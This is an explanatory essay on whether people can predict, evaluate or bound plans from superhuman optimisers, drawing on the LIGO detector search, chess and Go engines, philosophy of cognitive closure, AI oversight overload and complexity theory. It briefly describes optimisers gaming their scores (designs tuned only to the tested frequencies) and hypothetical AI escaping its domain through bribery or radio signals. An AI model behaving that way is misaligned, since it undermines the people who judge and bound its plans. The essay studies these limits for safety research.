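# Whether humans can evaluate and bound outcomes devised by superhuman optimisers

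## What it means to evaluate, predict and bound an outcome

An optimiser is a system that searches among many candidates for one that scores highly on some criterion. Chess programs search among moves, and route planners among routes. Recent AI systems search among proofs, computer code and engineering designs, and they sometimes return answers that no person had considered. People then have to decide whether to use those answers. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep capable AI systems from causing harm, have long worried about whether people can judge a proposal they could not have thought of and, if they can't, whether they can at least limit how badly it turns out.

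Mathematicians already face many such decisions. In October 2026 OpenAI released AI-written papers on 372 open problems in one day. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) notes that only 42 per cent came with a complete computer-checkable proof. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a dinner that November at which someone asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, was still several years off. News of the proof arrived the next morning. It fills 17 million lines of code, and according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026), an attempt at a version for human readers ran past 250,000 unreadable pages.

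### A detector that looked ridiculous

LIGO, the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory, detects ripples in space-time by bouncing laser light along two four-kilometre arms and comparing their lengths. After LIGO made its first detection in 2015, the Caltech physicist Rana Adhikari, who had led the detector's optimisation, wanted a better layout. He turned to search software that the physicist Mario Krenn had first written for table-top optics.

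Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* describes an AI's designs for LIGO. Nobody could understand the first outputs, and the team was still baffled after cleaning them up. Adhikari said that if a student had brought him such a design, he would have answered, "No, no, that's ridiculous." After months of work, the team found that the design worked by adding a three-kilometre ring in which the light circulates before it goes to the sensor. The ring probably exploits ideas that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but no one had tried in an experiment. Adhikari estimates that LIGO would have been 10 to 15 per cent more sensitive if the team had had those insights from the start.

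Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, estimate that one laser, two detectors and four mirrors or beamsplitters can be arranged in about 3,000 layouts, and ten such elements in more than 100 million, each with its own continuous settings. Their program, Urania, adjusted the hundreds of settings of a general template while a physics simulator computed how faint a signal each version could register. After about 1.5 million hours of processor time, it had found 50 designs that beat an already optimised version of LIGO's planned successor. In simulation, the best were two to five times as sensitive in the frequency bands they were meant for. According to the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light's *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events*, many of the tricks in these designs are still "completely alien" to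 the researchers.

Urania is the optimiser in this example. A plan is a sequence of actions, here building a detector with a given layout and running it. Its outcome is the resulting state of the world, which includes both signals from merging black holes and side effects such as mirrors that warm up and jitter. The judge is the person or group who accepts or rejects the optimiser's plans, here Adhikari's team and, behind it, whoever funds the construction. A bound is a justified limit on how bad an accepted outcome can be, or on how likely the judge is to accept a bad one.

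Search strength is the number of candidates an optimiser effectively compares before it picks one. The count is effective rather than literal because Urania followed the slope of the score, which reaches a good design in far fewer trials than random guessing would. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the risks of AI, proposed a measure of optimisation power in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). The power in bits is log₂(N/k), where N is the number of possible outcomes and k is the number that rank at least as high as the one achieved. A one-in-a-million result comes to 19.9 bits. *How to measure optimisation power* questions what counts as a random try. Dividing up the space of outcomes differently changes the number, so search strength is useful for little more than rough comparisons, such as judging that one search was much stronger than another.

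### Three tasks that come apart

Predicting means naming the optimiser's plan before the optimiser proposes it. Evaluating means judging a plan after it has been proposed. Bounding the harm means justifying a limit that holds for whichever plan is accepted, which doesn't require knowing which plan that will be. People discussing superhuman AI often confuse these three tasks, and so treat a failure to predict as a failure at all three.

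Adhikari's team could not predict the designs, but it could evaluate them with a simulator, though this took patience. It also had bounds from the start on any design, however strange, because Krenn and colleagues had written physical limits into the search. The search allowed no light path longer than four kilometres and no suspended mirror lighter than ten grams, and it heavily penalised any design that sent enough laser power through an optical element to distort it.

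The same paper describes where evaluation and bounds fell short. The simulator scored each design at 100 separate frequencies. When the researchers used fewer, Urania returned designs with very narrow resonances exactly at the tested frequencies. These designs scored very well but were useless at the frequencies in between. Later, after simplifying their favourite designs, the researchers found that the ones with short cavities had "unacceptably high" thermal noise, a jitter in the mirror coatings. The score did not include thermal noise, and the rules allowed cavities as short as ten centimetres. A bound covers the quantities that somebody thought to limit, and nobody had yet thought to limit thermal noise. The researchers then raised the minimum cavity length to five metres and ran the optimisation again.

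People can also evaluate a plan successfully by trying it. Krenn's group once asked its software for a way to entangle two particles of light that had never interacted, and the answer looked nothing like the known experiment. Krenn told Quanta Magazine that he "was convinced that it must be wrong". A separate mathematical analysis showed that it was right, and in December 2024 a team in China built the apparatus, which worked. Trial is an excellent way to judge a plan when failure would waste only a few months of laboratory time, but not when failure cannot be undone.

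### Vingean unpredictability

The standard argument that people cannot predict a superior optimiser uses chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It evaluated 200 million possible moves a second, according to Kasparov's *The Chess Master and the Computer* in The New York Review of Books. If you could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move in any position, you could play those moves against Kasparov and do as well as it did. Its programmers could not play at that level, so they could not predict its moves exactly, even though they had written the program.

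The argument is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about a superhumanly intelligent character and received a rejection letter saying that neither he nor anyone else could write it. People quote the second half of the argument less often. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital (a former online reference work on AI, much of it by Yudkowsky), explains that as a chess program gets stronger, we become less sure of its next move but surer that it will win.

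This is odd, since the moves determine the result. Arbital illustrates it with an imaginary opponent, RandomBlue. Before each move, you write down a probability for every move Deep Blue might play, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is then the same for both players, but your forecast of the game is different. If Deep Blue plays a move you thought unlikely, you conclude that it saw something you missed and that you are in more trouble than you believed. If RandomBlue plays one, you conclude that the random draw produced a bad move. You know that Deep Blue chooses its moves in order to win, and you cannot express that as a list of probable moves.

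That knowledge has conditions, which Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) illustrates with a friend driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. You cannot predict a single turn, but you are confident of where you will end up because you believe that the friend wants you to catch your flight and can find the way. If you doubted either, you would lose that confidence. The rules of chess fix a goal that everyone knows, but a planner acting in the world has whatever goal its builders managed to write down or train in. Being confident that it will reach that goal is reassuring only if the goal covers everything the judge cares about. Adhikari's team could have confidently predicted that Urania's designs would be sensitive, but the thermal noise would still have surprised them.

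A novice facing Deep Blue also knows something of a different kind, that the machine will not knock over the board. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent uncontainable when we cannot hold all its possible strategies in our own minds. Whether an agent is uncontainable depends on the domain. A strong chess program is uncontainable for the novice on the board but easy to contain in the room, where the novice can list the few things it might do. This bound rests on the program's options, so it would hold even if the program were playing to lose.

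The general rule, Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, applies only where perfect play is out of reach and people are predicting without the aid of a machine. A reader commented on the entry that a person with enough paper could predict Deep Blue's every move by working through its computations by hand. This is true, but it would take an unfeasible amount of time, and limits on what people can do in a given time are most of what matters in practice. The principle also implies that whoever designs or approves a more capable system has to approve it without knowing exactly what it will do.

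### Yampolskiy's proof

Computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has turned the chess argument into an impossibility result. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) defines unpredictability as our inability to predict "precisely and consistently" which specific actions an intelligent system will take, even when we know its final goals. The proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, they could make the same decisions themselves, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is defined as a system smarter than any person, so no person can predict its decisions.

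The middle step is debatable, since someone who predicts by running a copy of the program has not become smart in the relevant sense. Even if we accept it, the conclusion is narrow, because a single wrong forecast is enough to satisfy it. The subtitle of the journal version, also called *Unpredictability of AI*, refers to the impossibility of predicting "All Actions", which leaves room for predicting some of them. Yampolskiy grants that better-than-random statistical forecasts remain possible, and that we can usually predict a system's overall behaviour without predicting its intermediate steps. He cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on simple simulated systems whose detailed course nobody can compute except by running them, but whose large-scale behaviour follows simpler rules. He also quotes Michael Nielsen's suggestion that the laws of physics let us exclude some futures, however clever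 the agent.

The proof does not support the paper's conclusion that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". It concerns the prediction of particular actions, whereas a safety guarantee can concern a limit on results. Anybody could have said that Urania's next layout would contain no five-gram mirror, even though nobody could have predicted the layout itself. Perfect safety may be unattainable for other reasons, but those need separate arguments.

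*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) analyses mathematically, for a simple setting, how much an observer can rule out about an AI's decisions without predicting them. The observer watches the AI make decisions in a familiar environment. The AI always picks the decision with the highest expected utility according to its internal model of the world, and that model is right about what each decision does in the familiar environment. The environment then changes. The AI is *strongly predictable* if the same decision is now best under every internal model that fits the observations. It is *weakly predictable* if the observer can rule out at least one decision, because some alternative beats it under every such model. Weak predictability is enough for safety if the decisions ruled out are the dangerous ones.

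Sometimes the observer cannot exclude any decision. In the paper's example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments whose effects on ordinary patients it knows exactly. It then meets patients whose blood pressure is held fixed by a second drug. Two internal models fit all the earlier data but lead to opposite choices of treatment. With utility on a scale from 0 to 1 and no data, the advantage of one treatment over the other, as the AI sees it, could lie anywhere from −1 to 1. The observations narrow this to between −0.4 and 0.8, but the range still includes zero, so the observer can exclude neither treatment. Exclusion is generally easier when the new condition was already common in the old data. The theorem also assumes that the observer has a complete list of the possible decisions, which is reasonable for two treatments but not for a planner that can invent its own options.

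### Noughts and crosses, and the world around the board

In some domains, people can know all the options. Noughts and crosses is so small that a person who knows the basic strategies plays it perfectly, and Yudkowsky notes that even a perfect machine can then do no better than draw. Superior intelligence gives no advantage there because the human already understands the whole game. Vingean unpredictability also disappears, because no move can reveal a better strategy to players who already know what best play looks like.

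Yudkowsky immediately adds that the human is safe only as long as the machine cannot use its own transistors as a radio, get onto the internet and offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the human in the face. His *Logical game* separates logical chess, a universe consisting of a board, two players and the rules, from real-world chess, in which a player can drug the opponent or rearrange the pieces when nobody is looking. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* adds that a player can annoy the opponent, bribe the referees or sabotage the cameras so that the opponent appears to have cheated. *Rich domain* defines a domain as "rich" when its space of strategies is too large and irregular for us to search and its known workings do not let us easily place absolute bounds on what can happen. Almost no real-world domain clearly fails both conditions, as logical noughts and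 crosses does.

The novice can still be confident that Deep Blue will not tamper with the board, because it compared only legal moves inside its own representation of a chessboard. That representation did not include referees, so Deep Blue could not consider bribing them, and more speed would only have let it search more chess moves. Physical entanglement with the outside world is also not enough, alone, to let a system act outside the game. A pebble thrown on Earth tugs at the Moon, but Arbital itself doubts that an AI could isolate any effect of that kind and control it.

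*Rich domain* alludes to an evolutionary algorithm, a program that breeds designs by keeping the best scorers, which was supposed to produce a clock circuit but produced a radio instead. The algorithm had no information about radio, but it was scoring physical circuits, so any effect that raised the score counted, including a signal picked up from nearby equipment. Even a modest optimiser can therefore leave its intended domain if it tests its candidates in the physical world. A very strong one may stay inside its domain if it tests them only in a closed model and people act only on its answer within that model. Planners that run experiments, write software or negotiate with people are not confined to a closed model. They may also have information that the judge lacks. Yudkowsky uses the term strong cognitive uncontainability only for agents that can win in ways we would not recognise as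 winning even if we saw them in advance.

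## What people could devise given time and what they could understand

Failing to think of a plan is a smaller failure than failing to recognise it when shown it, and people often fail to recognise a plan that they would understand after an hour's explanation. Which of these a judge can do depends on how much help and time the judge has, and it is easy to switch from one set of conditions to another without noticing.

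### Five sets of plans

Take a particular judge, say a team of physicists, and a time limit T.

The *imagined* plans are the ones the team would think of before it had to decide. For example, physicists who want a better gravitational-wave detector will think of a stronger laser without help.

A plan is *devisable within T* if the team could produce it within time T and recognise it as worth choosing. Adhikari's team had not thought of the ring that Urania added to LIGO, but the underlying ideas were decades old. A team that spent five years looking for unusual layouts might well have found it.

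A plan is *recognisable within T* if the team could tell that it was good by seeing it, without an explanation. For example, a club chess player can search for an hour without finding a checkmate six moves deep, then see that it works as soon as somebody plays it out.

A plan is *understandable within T* if the team, given an explanation, could work out within T why it works and what else it does. Krenn could not tell that his software's entanglement scheme was right until he had a mathematical analysis of it.

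A plan is *checkable* if it can be tested reliably without anyone understanding it. For example, a computer can check all 17 million lines of the Riemann proof, even though nobody could follow the whole proof.

If T stays the same, the team can recognise whatever it could devise, because devising includes recognising. The other sets are not nested in this way. People can recognise a good option without understanding it, as when a chess master is sure that a move is good but can't say why. They can also understand a plan completely and hate it. A plan can be understandable without being checkable. For example, everyone may understand the terms of a peace treaty although no test can certify that the treaty will hold.

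Recognising a good plan also requires rejecting bad plans that resemble it, because a judge who approves every plan accepts all the good ones without recognising any of them.

### Why unlimited time proves too much

Given unlimited paper and time, a person could write out every plan that fits on one page, but they would not have devised any of them, because devising a plan requires selecting it from the alternatives. A page of 2,000 characters, written with 26 letters and a space, can be filled in 27²⁰⁰⁰ ways, or about 10²⁸⁶³, while the observable universe holds roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. If a one-page cure for some cancer exists, it would be among these pages, along with a great many that differ from it by one dose and would kill the patient. In Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation power, picking out one page takes 2,000 × log₂27, or about 9,500 bits, and writing out every page supplies none of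 them.

The claim that people could have come up with a plan only rules anything out if it means that these people, in this much time, would have found the plan and known what they had found. A time limit alone is not enough, because anybody can type any particular page in ten minutes, so in a sense any team could produce the cure by luck. Nor is it enough to require only that the team would recognise the plan, because with unlimited time they could try each page in turn.

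Running the optimiser's program by hand fails for a different reason. At one chess move a minute, a person would need 380 years to evaluate the 200 million moves that Deep Blue evaluated in a second, and about 68,000 years to reproduce three minutes of its search. They would then know which move Deep Blue would play, but their only reason for playing it would be that it scored highest. A commenter in the online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* makes the same point with the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that A(5,5) is far too large to write out. The commenter could probably compute it with endless paper and time, but this would have little to do with being able to explain the result.

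### An air conditioner in the eleventh century

To illustrate strong cognitive uncontainability, Yudkowsky imagines people in the eleventh century who want to cool a house. Running cool river water over surfaces indoors would make sense to them, but a sketch of an air conditioner would not, because they don't know the facts that explain why it works. The example assumes that nobody runs the machine for them or explains it.

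These householders would not imagine the air conditioner, could not devise it within a lifetime, and could not recognise it from the sketch. But if somebody runs it, they can immediately check at least whether it cools a room, by putting a hand in front of the vent.

If somebody explains the machine to the householders, whether they can understand it depends on T and on how much of it they have to understand. A liquid absorbs heat when it evaporates and releases it when it condenses, and the machine repeatedly evaporates the same liquid indoors and condenses it outdoors. People in hot countries already cooled their drinking water in porous jars, which work by evaporation, so an attentive scholar could probably follow this much in an afternoon. Understanding the compressor and the electric motor might take years.

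Understanding a plan also means working out its side effects. Manufacturers began filling many air conditioners with chlorofluorocarbons in the 1930s, but the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland did not work out that these gases could damage the ozone layer until 1974. By this standard, even the engineers who built the air conditioners did not fully understand them for about forty years.

If explanation is allowed, the air conditioner is an understandable plan, with T somewhere between an afternoon and several decades. Strong uncontainability is therefore a weaker property than incomprehensibility. The householders had the same kind of brain as their descendants and lacked only facts, which someone else could supply. A judge would be in a far worse position if a plan relied on concepts that no human could acquire, and philosophers disagree about whether such concepts exist.

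### Could anything stay beyond human understanding?

David Deutsch, a physicist and a founder of quantum computing, thinks not. He holds that humans are universal explainers, able to explain anything that can be explained. In the podcast interview Patel, *David Deutsch*, he argues roughly as follows:

1. A brain can run any program that a computer can run, apart from limits of speed and memory.
2. All hardware limits on thought come down to speed and memory. If mathematical insight needed a special part of the brain, that part could only be a computer, and an artificial device that sent the same signals would do the same job.
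3. People can add speed and memory, because they can use whatever technology a faster thinker uses.
4. Any being that understands something does so by running some program.

It follows that people can understand whatever any other being can. Deutsch does not state the fourth premise in these terms, but the conclusion depends on something like it.

It is also the premise most open to attack. The commenter who could compute the Ackermann function without understanding it denies that being able to run every program means being able to understand everything. Another participant in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* replies that Deutsch never equated the two, since he treats being a universal explainer as more than being a universal computer. That is a fair reading of Deutsch, but it means the argument from computation cannot establish the conclusion alone.

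The third premise changes who is judging. One commenter accepts that a future self with a gradually enlarged brain could come to understand anything, but doubts that it could come back and explain what it had learned. The commenter compares this to telling their kindergarten self what group theory implies for semiconductor physics. The child could have learned to manipulate the symbols, but without knowing why. People who have to judge an outcome now must do so with the brains they currently have.

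The same discussion quotes a second argument from Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity*. The astrophysicist Martin Rees had suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch answers that if more speed and memory would not let us understand these aspects, Rees is claiming that the world is not explicable, which is "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural". But something could have a good explanation that other minds can grasp and ours cannot. Deutsch rules this out only if he has already shown that there is just one kind of explainer.

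The philosopher Colin McGinn precisely defined the possibility that Deutsch rejects. A type of mind is *cognitively closed* to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to grasp that property or theory. McGinn thought that human minds are closed to whatever natural property of the brain accounts for consciousness. *Modularity of Mind* (Fodor, 1983) discusses a related thesis, "epistemic boundedness", which holds that the mind's structure restricts the kinds of problems people can deal with. *Epistemic boundedness* (1993) describes how a mind might be limited not only by lacking a concept but also by its grammar, the way it arrives at hypotheses or the machinery it runs on. The limits on a society may also differ from the limits on one person.

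Hofweber's *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?* gives the most careful case for facts that people cannot express in thought or language. Human minds evolved to deal with stable, middle-sized objects, so we should not expect them to represent everything. A honeybee cannot represent the fact that there is an economic crisis in Greece, and some other creature might similarly represent facts that we cannot. It would also be a remarkable coincidence if people could express every fact, and Hofweber sees no good explanation for why they could. But these arguments all rely on a common assumption, which Hofweber thinks there are good but not conclusive reasons to reject.

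He also argues by counting that there are more facts than sentences. One could number all the sentences of a human language 1, 2, 3 and so on, but there are too many real numbers to list this way, and for each there is the fact that it is a real number. This argument should not worry a judge, because an optimiser's plan and any explanation of it have to reach the judge as finite strings of symbols, so the optimiser could not have put the leftover facts into a report.

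A more worrying possibility is that some truths are beyond us in principle. Under what Hofweber calls the incommunicability test, a truth is beyond us in this way if a being that grasps it, has mastered our language and tries as hard as it can to tell us is bound to fail. An honest superhuman optimiser explaining its plan would be in a similar position to that being. It could overcome some obstacles by naming objects we had no way to refer to. It might also give us a new word for a property, though Hofweber notes that this could let us represent the property without understanding it. A judge could then correctly say that the plan would increase some newly named quantity, but not know whether the increase would be good.

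*Ineffable facts, deep ignorance, and the sub-algebra hypothesis* (Oxford University Press) suggests why nobody seems to run into inexpressible facts, even if they are all around us. If whole numbers could think, but only about one another and about addition, subtraction and multiplication, every question they asked would have a whole number as its answer, so they would never suspect that fractions existed. Cause and explanation might likewise lead us only from things we can describe to other things we can describe. Inexpressible facts would then seldom matter to an engineer. A reader objected below the article that numbers able to multiply could work out division and so invent fractions. Mathematicians do construct fractions from pairs of whole numbers, so the illustration may support Deutsch's view more than the opposing view.

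Vlerick and Boudry make a related criticism of McGinn in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*. They argue that he set out to show that people cannot reach a true theory of certain things, but gave reasons only for thinking that people would find such a theory psychologically hard to grasp. Physicists calculate with quantum mechanics, test it and build devices with it, though few would claim they can picture what it describes. A judge who could trace a plan's effects in this way would understand the plan well enough for most purposes.

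Neither side has a decisive argument. Deutsch's argument requires that being able to compute something implies being able to understand it, which he has not shown. His opponents cannot give an example of an inexpressible fact, because stating one would express it, and their best candidates for incomprehensible facts are old philosophical problems that may be hard rather than incomprehensible.

A judge with a deadline, though, cannot evaluate a plan that takes too long to understand, any more than one that is too strange to understand. If engineers needed 300 years to understand a plan for rebuilding their country's electricity grid but had to answer by spring, Deutsch would not expect them to manage it. He told Patel that the two of them could have only so many conversations before they died, and that some route-planning problems would take longer to solve than the universe will last. Hofweber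 sets aside what is out of reach only for lack of time. For example, anyone can state the distance between two of the Earth's roughly 10²⁴ grains of sand, but nobody will ever state all the distances.

The dispute matters more for what people do before they must decide on a plan. If Deutsch is right, better teaching and tools will eventually make any plan understandable, so a society that can postpone the decision has a reason to do so. But if there are subjects people can never understand, waiting won't help with those, and people will need ways to test plans without understanding them.

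### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knew

How much teaching can do is partly an empirical question. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach four of the world's best chess players ideas that people had not found for themselves. The ideas came from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength by playing against itself.

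AlphaZero's neural network represents each chess position as a long list of numbers, z. The researchers took a line of play that AlphaZero preferred and one that it rejected. They then looked for a list of weights, v, that had as few non-zero entries as possible and satisfied v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every step, where z⁺ represents the position in the preferred line and z⁻ the position in the rejected one. They treated each such v as a candidate concept, something that the preferred line has more of, and collected other positions in which the same v separated the preferred line from the rejected one.

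The researchers then discarded most of the candidate concepts. They first removed the 97.6 per cent that they could not teach to a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero, one that chose the same move as the full program less than a fifth of the time. They then removed 27.1 per cent of the rest because AlphaZero's games did not account for them consistently better than human games did, which left fewer than one in fifty of the original candidates. Many of the discarded concepts were familiar ideas or fitted only a single position, so the figure does not measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is unteachable. But the grandmasters were shown only concepts that had been selected for teachability.

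All four players had held a world championship title. Each first tried to solve four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's own continuations for the same puzzles, without any verbal explanation or labels showing which puzzles shared a concept. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
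|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25 per cent to 47 per cent. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which tempted Black to chase it with a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour seemed to achieve nothing except to advance Black's pawn. Several moves later, AlphaZero gave up its queen for two lesser pieces, and White stood better because the pawn's advance had exposed Black's king. If the pawn had not moved, White would have been losing. The grandmaster did not find this plan, but it takes only a few sentences to explain. On new puzzles for the same concept, the grandmaster's score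 rose from zero to two out of four.

The researchers call the result a proof of concept. With only four players, differences in puzzle difficulty could account for part of the gain. The players may also have learned from AlphaZero's solutions only to look for strange moves, and there was no comparison group studying unrelated AlphaZero puzzles to test this. Still, it was right to test the players on new cases. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes the same standard for a superhuman chess concept, which is whether a person can predict how it applies to a position they haven't seen. By that standard, a few dozen puzzles enabled the grandmasters to devise some of the plans that had been beyond them. About half of those plans remained beyond them, even though they were among the people best able to learn from AlphaZero and chess moves have no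 side effects beyond the board.

*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) later tried to put such ideas into words by asking eight language models why a chess engine's best move was better than a weaker one. Each explanation had to be a feature that a small program could detect on the board. The test was whether the feature appeared in new positions that followed from the good move and was absent from those where the player had lost the advantage. Fable 5, asked directly, averaged 3.1 per cent on this test. One of its explanations was that White's queen stood on one particular square and Black's on another, which was true of all the examples but explained nothing. Its score rose to 29.6 per cent when it first built up a stock of general features, testing each against 200,000 positions.

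Fifteen titled players then compared explanations produced by the two methods. They preferred the better-tested kind in 59.9 per cent of 232 responses, but the confidence interval included an even split. When two players judged the same pair, they agreed only 63 per cent of the time. So an explanation can be true and fluent but not apply to the next position, and experts are not very good at telling which explanations will apply. The scores do not show whether an explanation reflects the engine's own calculation.

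Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, built a model called QUEEN that explains the moves it chooses. They connected a near-superhuman chess network to a small language model, then repeatedly trained the combined model on explanations it had improved by looking ahead. Its estimated rating rose from 1782 to 2697, close to the 2730 of a median grandmaster. QUEEN therefore plays at about the level of a strong human while explaining its moves, which leaves open whether words can explain superhuman play. They used another language model to grade the coherence of the explanations, and did not test whether people learned from them.

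Go players have had longer to learn from superhuman programs. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, playing one move that its team thought a human had a one-in-10,000 chance of choosing. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly the unsettled areas of the board depended on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. This dependence was roughly level until 2007 and rose from 2008, while Go programs were improving. It peaked between 2016 and 2019, then settled at a higher level than before AlphaGo. Professionals now leave more fights unresolved at once, much as the programs do. The timing alone can't prove that the programs caused this change, but professionals train with them daily. Ten years after AlphaGo's win, professionals still make more mistakes as unresolved fights accumulate,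 while the programs' error rate seems to stay low.

### Too much to read

A grandmaster can spend an afternoon on one position, but many people who judge AI output have less time than that. Even a judge with enough time to understand any one plan may not have enough to understand them all, because the times add up. An expert who needed a week to understand each of the 372 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in one day would take about seven years.

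Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the volume of AI output may overwhelm human oversight "long before" AI produces anything beyond expert understanding. According to their paper, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all say that AI writes at least 75 per cent of their new code. In leading open-source AI projects, they found that the amount of code had grown while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line, and far fewer still on code from automated accounts. They also quote an Anthropic employee who, on days when everything breaks, realises "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

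Comments per line measure attention rather than understanding, and a careful reviewer may have nothing to add. "Long before" also seems too strong as a general claim, since Urania's detector designs baffled specialists who had months to study them. But the argument is convincing for ordinary software, because the code doesn't have to be superhuman. Dividing the work among more reviewers helps when the pieces are independent, as mathematical papers often are. It helps less when the pieces interact, because two changes that are harmless alone can together cause a failure that neither reviewer could see.

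Reviewers may also get slower. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising AI agents wears away the skills that supervision needs. People asked to approve one step after another stop paying close attention, and those who no longer do the work themselves lose the knowledge needed to spot mistakes. Much of the paper's evidence comes from older kinds of automation and from tasks such as essay writing, so the size of the effect for AI agents is uncertain. This is the opposite of what happened in chess and Go, probably because the grandmasters were trying to learn from the machine and still had to find the moves themselves, whereas a reviewer approving code usually wants to get it finished.

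Bodkin and colleagues propose that a company should continue a piece of work only if the people responsible understand it. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work, such as a change to how the company trains its models, and question the team without letting them consult an AI, much as examiners question a doctoral student. The team as a whole would have to show that it thoroughly understood the design and how the implementation behaves. It would not have to explain why the trained model behaves as it does, which nobody in the industry can fully do. If the team failed, work on that piece would stop until it could pass. Because auditors would examine only a sample, a pass would be evidence that the team was keeping up, but would not show that anyone understood the unexamined pieces.

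## Whether checking a plan is easier than finding one

Many AI safety researchers hope that people can manage with less understanding than Bodkin and colleagues' audits require, because checking an answer often takes much less skill than finding one. They usually put this as "verification is easier than generation". If this holds for superhuman optimisers' plans, a judge could safely accept some plans that no human could have devised.

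### P and NP

Much of the claim's authority comes from complexity theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how much time and memory computations need. Suppose a host has to choose which of 100 people to invite to a party, subject to several hundred rules. Each rule lists three conditions and requires at least one to hold, such as "invite Ana, or invite Ben, or leave out Carl". Anyone can check a guest list by going through the rules one by one. Finding a list that satisfies every rule seems much harder. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible lists, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. Computer scientists call this kind of problem 3-SAT.

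*P* is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. The question "Does any guest list satisfy all the rules?" is in NP because a satisfying list is such a proof. Every problem in P is also in NP, since the checker can ignore the proof and solve the problem directly. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same. Aaronson's *P vs. NP for Dummies* puts it informally as whether trying the possibilities one by one is ever essentially the best method.

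In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes tens of thousands of problems that either all have a fast method or all lack one, and nobody knows which. Examples include 3-SAT, planning a salesman's shortest route and finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Now that the Riemann Hypothesis is proved, Fortnow considers this question, known as P versus NP, the biggest open problem in mathematics, and he advises readers not to expect AI to settle it soon.

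Most experts believe that P and NP differ. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) gives two reasons, though neither is a proof. Many people have looked for a fast method without success, and a fast method for 3-SAT would give one for every problem in NP. In November 2026 Anthropic proved an algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP, about how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute certain formulas. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) ranks it as the year's most important result in the field so far, but whether P and NP differ remains open.

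The optimiser has already found a plan, so the judge only needs a quick way to check it. Problems in NP have a quick check for any proposed solution, whether or not finding one is hard. But being in NP guarantees a quickly checkable proof only when the answer is "yes", meaning that a solution exists. Suppose a host needs a guest list that satisfies certain rules. One such list proves that the rules can be satisfied. If no list satisfies them, nobody knows a kind of proof that is always short, and the host may have to rule out an astronomical number of lists. Safety claims are often like this second case, because they assert that no chain of events would turn the plan into a disaster.

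### What the refuted hypothesis changes

If P and NP differ, finding a solution to 3-SAT sometimes takes longer than any fixed power of the input's length. Many researchers had assumed that it takes much longer still. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, holds that for some constant c > 0 every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables (the possible guests, in the example). A stronger version holds that as the rules become longer, no method can remain much faster than trying all 2ⁿ possibilities. This seemed reasonable, because after more than 50 years of effort the best algorithms still barely improved on brute force (Beame, 2024, *ETH, SETH and Fine-Grained Complexity, Lifting*).

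OpenAI refuted both versions on 26 October 2026. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm takes 2^O(n log log n / √log n) steps, multiplied by a power of the input's size. The exponent still grows with n, but eventually more slowly than any fixed fraction of n, which the hypothesis had ruled out. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later with a separate refutation, found by an internal Claude model. Both companies supplied computer-checked proofs.

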